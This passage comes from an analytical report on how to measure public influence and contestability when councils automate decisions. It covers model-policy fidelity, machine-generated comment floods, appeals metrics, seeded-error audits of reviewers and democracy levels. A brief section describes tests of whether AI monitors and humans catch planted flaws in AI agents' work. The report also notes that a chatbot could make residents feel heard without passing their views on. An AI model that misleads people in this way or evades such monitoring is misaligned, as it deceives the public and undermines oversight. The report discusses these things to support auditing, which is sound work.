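In the credit data, the five models were about equally inaccurate, although the similarity of their weights to the organisation's ranged from −0.25 to 0.06. Models with similar accuracy therefore differed somewhat in how they decided. But a simple statistical model got 71.5% of the cases right, far more than any of the five, so this is weak evidence that capable systems often reach the same decisions in different ways. In the court data, models with higher weight similarity tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of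 0.85.

Weller and Barkett also changed an input by telling the models which features the organisation treated as strong, moderate or weak indicators, then estimated the models' weights again. On the court cases, GPT-5.4-nano's similarity to the court rose from −0.21 to about 0.70. On the credit cases, every model became more similar to the organisation, but none scored above 0.21.

The models also followed some parts of the credit policy more than others. The average weight they gave to an applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, closer to the organisation's policy. The weight on being a foreign worker fell in four of the five models, although the policy relied on it. That may well be good, but an average measure of responsiveness can hide which instructions a system follows. If residents told a budget system to favour buses and to protect the library, researchers would have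 to test each instruction separately.

Asking a system what influenced it isn't an adequate substitute for analysing its decisions. Claude labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 57% of cases, but the models' actual decisions gave it less weight, on average, than the organisation had. Weller and Barkett's method, however, can detect only the features that researchers have coded, and it assumes that each adds to or subtracts from a decision independently. Their data also contain no measure of public opinion, so the results concern fidelity to an organisation, not responsiveness to the people it affects.

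### Comparing decisions before and after automation

Where researchers can't rerun a system, they can compare a council's decisions before and after it started using one. Suppose that before automation, a ten-point rise in support for a proposal made the council five points more likely to adopt it, but afterwards only one point more likely. Responsiveness has fallen by four points, but automation might not be the only cause. If responsiveness also fell by one point in similar towns that kept human officials, the best estimate of automation's effect is a fall of three points.

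This estimate depends on the two groups of towns being comparable. Councils might automate because their budgets are tight, and a council with little money can't respond to much. Councils might also automate routine decisions first, on which residents have weak opinions. A region that planned to introduce the system everywhere could choose at random which towns went first, which would remove most of these problems.

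A third approach is to look only at conflicts between a system's default and public opinion. Researchers would run the system without public input to find its default, then identify the decisions on which most residents wanted something else. This is a good way to detect a system that agrees with residents only by coincidence. But conflicts may be rare. If the majority won none of 20 conflicts, its true rate of winning could be as high as about 14%. With 100 conflicts and no wins, that upper limit would be about 3%.

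Enns's criticism also applies here, because selecting cases where groups disagree can distort comparisons between them. Researchers should therefore report results for all decisions as well as for those where the groups disagreed. If they can rerun the system, they should also test every combination of northern and southern opinion rather than rely on the disagreements that happened to occur.

### Floods of comments

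All of these tests assume that the researchers know what people want, which is harder to learn when some comments are machine-written. Suppose 1,000 residents each send the council one comment, with 500 for buses, 300 for the tax cut and 200 for parks. One person then uses a chatbot to send 1,000 more for the tax cut. A system that follows the comments perfectly now recommends the tax cut, which has 65% of the comments but the support of only 30% of residents. The system would still pass an input test, because it responds to the comments it receives, even though its recommendation no longer reflects what residents want.

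People can overwhelm a government office with submissions even without AI. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe how, after the 2020 American election, activists sent Maricopa County, Arizona, so many public records requests that it had to divert substantial staff time from running elections. The effort of writing previously kept submissions to a number officials could read. AI removes most of that effort, and once one group floods a council, others have a reason to do the same just to remain visible.

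Councils can use AI to filter the comments, but the filter then affects whose comments are counted. Suppose it removes 90% of the machine-written comments and mistakenly removes 5% of the genuine ones. Buses are left with 475 comments, the tax cut with 385 and parks with 190, so the residents' favourite leads again. If the person sends 5,000 machine-written comments instead, 500 get through and the tax cut wins with 785. A stricter filter would stop more of them but also reject more residents' comments, including those from people who used a chatbot only to tidy their own words. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that detection works less well after paraphrasing or light editing.

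Their proposals include a way for people to prove they are human without giving up their privacy. A council could then count people instead of comments, so many comments from one person would count once. They also want researchers to test participation channels under heavy load. For the town, this would mean adding increasing numbers of generated comments and recording when the recommendation changes and how many genuine comments no longer reach an official. An occasional survey of randomly chosen residents would be an independent check, because nobody can enter it by writing more comments.

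### Opinions that the system has shaped

A system can also pass an input test while influencing the inputs. If its published advice persuades more residents to want buses, congruence rises. The system might still change its advice if residents' comments changed, but the advice itself makes their comments less likely to change.

To detect this, researchers could survey residents before the recommendation comes out, or delay its publication by a few weeks in some randomly chosen neighbourhoods. The difference in opinion between those neighbourhoods and the others would show the recommendation's effect, but not whether that effect was bad. Scudder and Grillos point out that fair public discussion is supposed to change people's minds, and that officials can sometimes lead opinion in a more democratic direction.

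Scudder and Grillos propose measuring uptake separately from whether people get their way. Uptake means that decision-makers listen to people and give their views fair consideration. Measuring it separately helps distinguish people who were ignored from people who had a fair hearing and lost. Scudder and Grillos cite experimental evidence that Americans respond as favourably to being heard by elected officials as to getting the policy they want.

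When people give their views to an AI, feeling heard may be a poor guide to whether they influenced the decision. A chatbot could thank each resident and accurately restate their argument even if no official learned of it. Researchers would therefore have to check whether an argument reached the decision-makers and whether they addressed it when explaining their decision.

### Data that exist and data that are missing

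Gilens's publicly available data combine opinion and policy outcomes for well over a thousand proposals. But they cover US national policy before modern AI, and they include only proposals that pollsters asked about, so they may omit options that someone kept off the agenda. Weller and Barkett's data contain many AI decisions but nothing about what the public wanted. Neither dataset can show whether automation has changed the public's influence.

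To show whether outcomes change when people want something else, a dataset would need to record what a random sample of residents wanted for each decision, what information the AI system received, what it recommended, what it would have recommended without public input, and what officials did. It would also need to include where those residents live and other relevant characteristics, so that researchers could check whether the system responded to only some residents. One town makes too few major decisions for reliable estimates, so many towns would have to use the same format.

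Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend that institutions keep much of the technical part of this record by default, including the inputs, the model and prompt versions, and the model's sources and uncertainty. They also want officials to be able to see how a recommendation changes when the relevant conditions change. With these records, auditors could repeat an old decision with different public comments. That wouldn't be possible for the human officials the system replaced, so towns would need to start recording opinions and decisions before they automate.

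## Can people challenge decisions and the rules behind them, and how is that measured?

Contestability is how far affected people can challenge a decision, or the rule behind it, and get it changed. Without it, southern residents would benefit little if good records showed that the town's software had ignored them for years.

Suppose the town spends its surplus on buses and adds a free minibus for people who can't walk to a bus stop. Software decides who qualifies, based on each applicant's age, hospital visits and distance from the nearest stop. It turns down a 58-year-old woman, who could object at three levels.

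| Level | Her objection | What changes if she wins |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | The software used her old address | She gets the service |
| The rule or category | Counting hospital visits misses people who see only their family doctor | Others in her position can qualify too |
| Authority over the rules | The software company chose the criteria and no resident approved them | Residents or their council set the criteria |

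An appeals office with power only over single decisions could treat her fairly and still leave her neighbours with a bad rule.

### Explanation, recourse and contestation

Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts in AI regulation and design for *Two Means to an End Goal*. The paper defines explainability as providing information about a system's logic, main parameters and purposes, and contestability as people's ability to challenge the system's decisions. A person may need an explanation before they can object to a decision, but an explanation doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider it.

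Someone who seeks recourse, by contrast, accepts the decision as correct and changes their own situation. A borrower might pay off other debts and reapply for a loan, and the woman might move further from the bus stop.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, give a formal account of what it means for a decision to be wrong. They compare three decisions, where 1 means yes and 0 means no:

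correct by the decision-maker's own aim: d* = y

supported by the person's true features: d = 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0

actually made: d̂ = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0

Here y is 1 if the woman really can't reach the stop. The software can't observe this, so it relies on features such as her age and address. The probability that someone with her true features, x, can't reach the stop is p(x), and τ is the threshold for a yes. The model's estimate, p̂, and the recorded features, x̃, can both be wrong. A decision is epistemically contestable if d̂ differs from d, and normatively contestable if d̂ differs from d*.

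Suppose the threshold is 0.5. Using her old address, the model estimates a probability of 0.4 that she can't manage the walk, so the software refuses her. Her correct address raises the probability to 0.7, which makes the refusal epistemically contestable. If the old address had been correct, the refusal would have followed from the features the software uses. But she might still have been one of the 40% of such people who can't manage the walk, and the refusal would then be normatively contestable. To show this, she would need evidence the software doesn't use, such as a doctor's letter.

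Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. This example involves two of them, incorrect data and overlooked evidence. The third is predictive multiplicity, which means that equally good models give different answers about the same person. Suppose the developer trains 100 models on the same data, changing only arbitrary details such as the random starting point, and 30 would accept the woman while 70 would refuse her. Whichever answer is right, at least 30% of the models are wrong about her.

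The 30 models that would accept her may be the mistaken ones, so the split doesn't mean there is a 30% chance that her refusal was wrong. Disagreement between models therefore seems a better reason to review a decision than to reverse it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) adopts a standard that fits this case, under which evidence is compelling if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review.

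Common explanation tools provide weaker evidence. Such a tool might report that living further from the stop would lower the woman's chances, which contradicts common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even when common sense is right, this conflict shows only that the model errs somewhere near her case, so the decision about her could still be correct.

By design, this framework doesn't cover challenges to the decision-maker's aims or tolerance for error. If the council lowered the threshold to 0.3, the woman would qualify even with the wrong address, but she can't use the framework to argue that 0.5 is too strict.

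### Successful appeals and corrected errors

Suppose the software makes 10,000 decisions in a year and 600 of them are wrong. Sixty people appeal and 45 win, so the council can truthfully report that 75% of appeals succeed. But even if every win corrects a real error, the process has corrected only 45 of the 600 errors, or 7.5%.

The two rates can also move in opposite directions.

| Appeals process | Appeals | Wins | Success rate | Errors corrected |
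|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current process | 60 | 45 | 75% | 7.5% |
| A fee deters all but the most certain | 20 | 19 | 95% | 3.2% |
| Every refusal letter includes a simple form | 2,000 | 540 | 27% | 90% |

The process with the lowest success rate helps by far the most people. To calculate the share of errors corrected, the council needs to know the total number of errors, which it can't learn from appeals. Auditors could estimate that total by re-examining a random sample of all decisions. If they found 30 errors in a sample of 500, the year's total would probably be between 400 and 850, so the council would have corrected about 5% to 11% of them.

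The council should also measure:

- **Time** from an appeal to a remedy, including appeals that are still open. Otherwise it could look fast by never closing the hard ones.
- **Cost** to the person appealing, in money and hours, including people who gave up.
- **Reach** across groups. If the north and south each had 300 errors and the process corrected 38 in the north and seven in the south, the rates would be 13% and 2%.
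- **Rules changed** after challenges, and how many other decisions each change corrected.

Rule changes can matter more than all the individual appeals. If an out-of-date address file caused 400 of the 600 errors, a single appeal could lead the council to replace the file and rerun every affected decision. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, recommends an impartial second look with published timelines and remedies that fix both outcomes and rules. Counting amended rules could reward trivial changes, so auditors should check whether the same errors recur the following year.

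### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to contest decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation might try to get around this right by having an employee approve each decision, although Freiesleben and colleagues note that the European Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly in a 2023 case on credit scores. The employee's review protects people only if the employee notices errors and acts on them.

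*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests sending overseers cases they ought to flag and seeing whether they do. For the minibus, auditors could hide 50 invented applications with wrong decisions among 1,000 real ones. A reviewer who approves every decision will catch none of them. The auditors should also add invented applications with correct decisions, to detect reviewers who catch all 50 errors by rejecting every decision.

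*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build and test software, also recommends comparing how often reviewers override a machine with how often the machine is wrong. If the minibus software makes mistakes in 6% of cases and reviewers override it in 1.2%, they catch at most a fifth of its errors. The paper further recommends that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that review turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many cases, and suggests auditing a sample of cases where the reviewer agreed with the system.

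The seeded errors have to be as hard to spot as real ones. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) found that stricter security settings reduced false matches but made the remaining ones harder for people to catch. A council that kept seeding the same obvious errors while its software improved would overestimate how well its reviewers catch real ones.

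*Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight in public services depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, who can't correct errors they never see. If the software passes on 30% of its errors and reviewers catch 80% of those, the town catches 24% overall. Auditors can measure this rate by inserting the seeded errors before the software chooses which cases to pass on. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test for companies where AI monitors check AI agents' work and refer possible problems to people. The test would measure the share of planted flaws that both the monitors and the people miss. The paper reports that nobody has run or publicly shared a comparable test of those human reviewers.

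A comment on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that such tests concentrate on failures someone has already thought of. They can also miss bad incentives, for example if staff notice an error but stay silent for fear of liability. Auditors should therefore record both whether somebody flagged the error and whether the decision changed.

### Standing to challenge categories

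Neither appeals nor seeded errors test the council's criteria. Mushkani describes a model that rates how inclusive streets are. Its developers trained it on 12 people's ratings of 60 locations, then applied it to about 45,000 street images. Participants associated inclusivity with accessibility, activity, acceptance, safety and belonging, but a model that works from photographs can shift the meaning toward what looks attractive. A resident who gets her street's rating corrected may still have no say over what "inclusive" means.

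Mushkani calls what she lacks procedural standing, which is the ability of affected people to influence, contest, revise, veto or appeal decisions about a system instead of just supplying data to it. He proposes an audit with five dimensions, Pluralistic Lifecycle Governance, to check whether people have it. The last column applies the audit to the minibus.

| Dimension | Question | Evidence an auditor might look for |
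|---|---|---|
| Ontological openness | Can people challenge the categories and measures? | Objections to counting hospital visits, with the council's replies |
| Epistemic inclusion | What kinds of knowledge count as evidence? | Disabled residents' own accounts, alongside medical records |
| Procedural authority | Do participants have power or only a voice? | A right to pause the software or require a named official to respond |
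| Evaluation pluralism | Do the results preserve disagreement and uncertainty? | Figures showing where human assessors disagreed |
| Lifecycle accountability | Who is responsible after launch? | Audit dates, a log of appeals and conditions for withdrawing the software |

Auditors classify each dimension as documented, partially documented, absent or unknown, and record their disagreements instead of averaging them. They must distinguish disclosure from authority, because residents who can read the council's published criteria can't necessarily change them. Similarly, a workshop gives residents authority only if its conclusions are binding or the council has to respond to them.

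Mushkani doesn't offer the audit as a validated score. Nobody has shown that different auditors would reach the same results or that using the audit improves governance. It also relies heavily on documents, which may list rights that residents can't use in practice. Auditors should therefore count how often residents used each right and record what happened when they did.

### How 43 real challenges ended

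*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 public challenges to AI systems and the institutions behind them. The table shows how many cases had each recorded outcome, and one case can appear in several rows.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| The institution abandoned the system or project | 16 |
| Policy or institutional practice changed | 15 |
| People received compensation or restitution | 7 |
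| The institution repaired the system | 5 |
| Little or nothing changed | 6 |
| The dispute was at least partly unresolved | 16 |

Institutions changed or dropped systems more often than they compensated the people affected. Pi and colleagues drew on news reports, earlier research and a database of AI incidents, so they mostly found high-profile disputes, and their figures aren't success rates for challenges in general. Like the town's appeals record, their data leave out people who never challenged anything. At least one entry is also inconsistent. They record compensation in a dispute over McDonald's time-tracking software, but their summary describes the proceedings as ongoing.

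The cases are more useful for showing why some challenges take so long. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm that lowered nearly 40% of students' A-level grades. The government reversed the decision within days, partly because it could use teachers' assessments instead.

In 2012, a dispute began in Idaho over a formula that set care budgets under Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. The American Civil Liberties Union sued the state, which claimed that the formula was a trade secret. The plaintiffs then argued that they had been denied a meaningful chance to contest cuts, and a 2017 settlement required the state to replace the formula and improve appeals. In 2025 a court found the state's health department in contempt because of delays. Researchers who stopped following the case at the settlement would have recorded a success, although the dispute was still unresolved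 in 2026.

Pi and colleagues found that challenges did better when people could trace a harm to a particular institution, form coalitions, point to a workable alternative and get a ruling enforced. Strength in one of these often couldn't make up for weakness in another. Several European authorities fined the facial-recognition company Clearview AI, for example, but it largely avoided paying by arguing that it was outside their jurisdiction.

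### How much authority does the public have?

People can also challenge who makes the rules. In 2019, after a campaign by 26 organisations, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–1 to ban the city's use of facial recognition and to require public approval for new surveillance tools.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes six Democracy Levels that describe how much power an authority, such as a company or government, has handed to a democratic process. This section applies them to the minibus criteria.

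| Level | Role of the public process | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The council writes the criteria alone |
| L1 | Informs the decision | A residents' panel makes recommendations and the council uses what it likes |
| L2 | Specifies a decision that takes effect by default | The panel writes the criteria, and the council can amend or veto them only by a procedure set in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The council must adopt the panel's criteria if they are feasible |
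| L4 | Starts automatically and is binding | A new panel meets whenever audits find errors in more than 5% of decisions |
| L5 | Governs the process itself | Residents' bodies that check one another decide when panels meet and how they work |

The levels describe only how much power has moved, so a panel made up only of northerners could operate at L3. Ovadya and colleagues therefore separately assess whether a process is representative, well informed and deliberative, whether the authority can bind itself to the result, and whether the public trusts the process. They warn that moving a poor process to a higher level can commit everyone to a bad decision.

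One body can operate at different levels for different kinds of decision. Ovadya and colleagues put Meta's Oversight Board at L4 for individual posts, where users can get a binding ruling, but at L1 for general policy, where the board can only make recommendations. The board was also not designed to represent the public democratically.

In 2023 Anthropic ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI, in which a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and evaluated principles for an AI model to follow. Anthropic removed duplicates, slightly altered the principles and trained a research model on them. It later used one of the clauses to train a released model. Anthropic was not obliged to do so, and Ovadya and colleagues describe the exercise as arguably a move from L0 to L1. It could have reached L2 if Anthropic had decided in advance how it would edit the principles and on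 what grounds it could reject them.

A more recent example is Mushkani's project on images of public spaces, whose dataset appeared in 2025. Members of community organisations chose the criteria for judging the images, so they influenced what the model learned. Ovadya and colleagues don't rate this project, but Mushkani reports no commitment that bound its developers in advance, so the evidence supports only L1.

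### Paralysis and capture

More contestability isn't always better. Steering capacity also requires outcomes to follow people's aims, and if residents can reopen every decision, the town may keep changing its plan and never get a working minibus.

For individual decisions, though, the burden may be manageable. If each of 2,000 appeals took an hour, they would occupy roughly one full-time employee for a year. Challenges to rules are more disruptive, because people plan around the rules. Mushkani proposes provisional consensus, in which institutions make a decision, give public reasons, record dissent and leave a way to revise the decision. The minibus could keep running under the current criteria while a panel reviewed them, and the council could limit such reviews to once a year unless someone produced evidence of serious harm. Later review wouldn't work for a decision that is hard to undo,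 such as selling the town's water supply, so residents would need to be able to challenge it beforehand.

Ovadya and colleagues argue that democratic processes don't have to be slow if people invest in better ones. This claim is plausible, but they give no timings to support it. In Idaho, much of the delay came from the institution's failure to carry out a settlement it had already accepted.

Organised groups may also capture the process. Pi and colleagues find that coalitions help challenges succeed and that many affected people lack the legal and technical resources to bring one. In New Zealand, the public health service prioritised surgery using a score that gave some weight to ethnicity, to reduce existing inequities. After a political and public backlash, it announced in 2024 that it would stop using the score, even though a review had found it ethically justifiable. Critics had called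 the score discriminatory, while its supporters could reasonably say that the backlash had overridden the interests of the patients the score was meant to help. If researchers only counted rule changes, they would record this as a success whichever side was right, so they also need to record who gained, who lost and whether both had a hearing.

The town can make outcomes depend less on who complains. Random audits can find errors affecting people who never appeal, and when one appeal reveals a faulty address file, the council can correct every decision based on it. A randomly selected panel could hear challenges to the criteria, so that a well-organised minority doesn't become a decisive coalition just by turning up in large numbers. Mushkani also recommends paying participants, translating materials and limiting how much institutions ask of them. Abolishing challenges wouldn't prevent capture,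 because organised groups could still lobby the council privately. It would also take away other residents' formal way to object.
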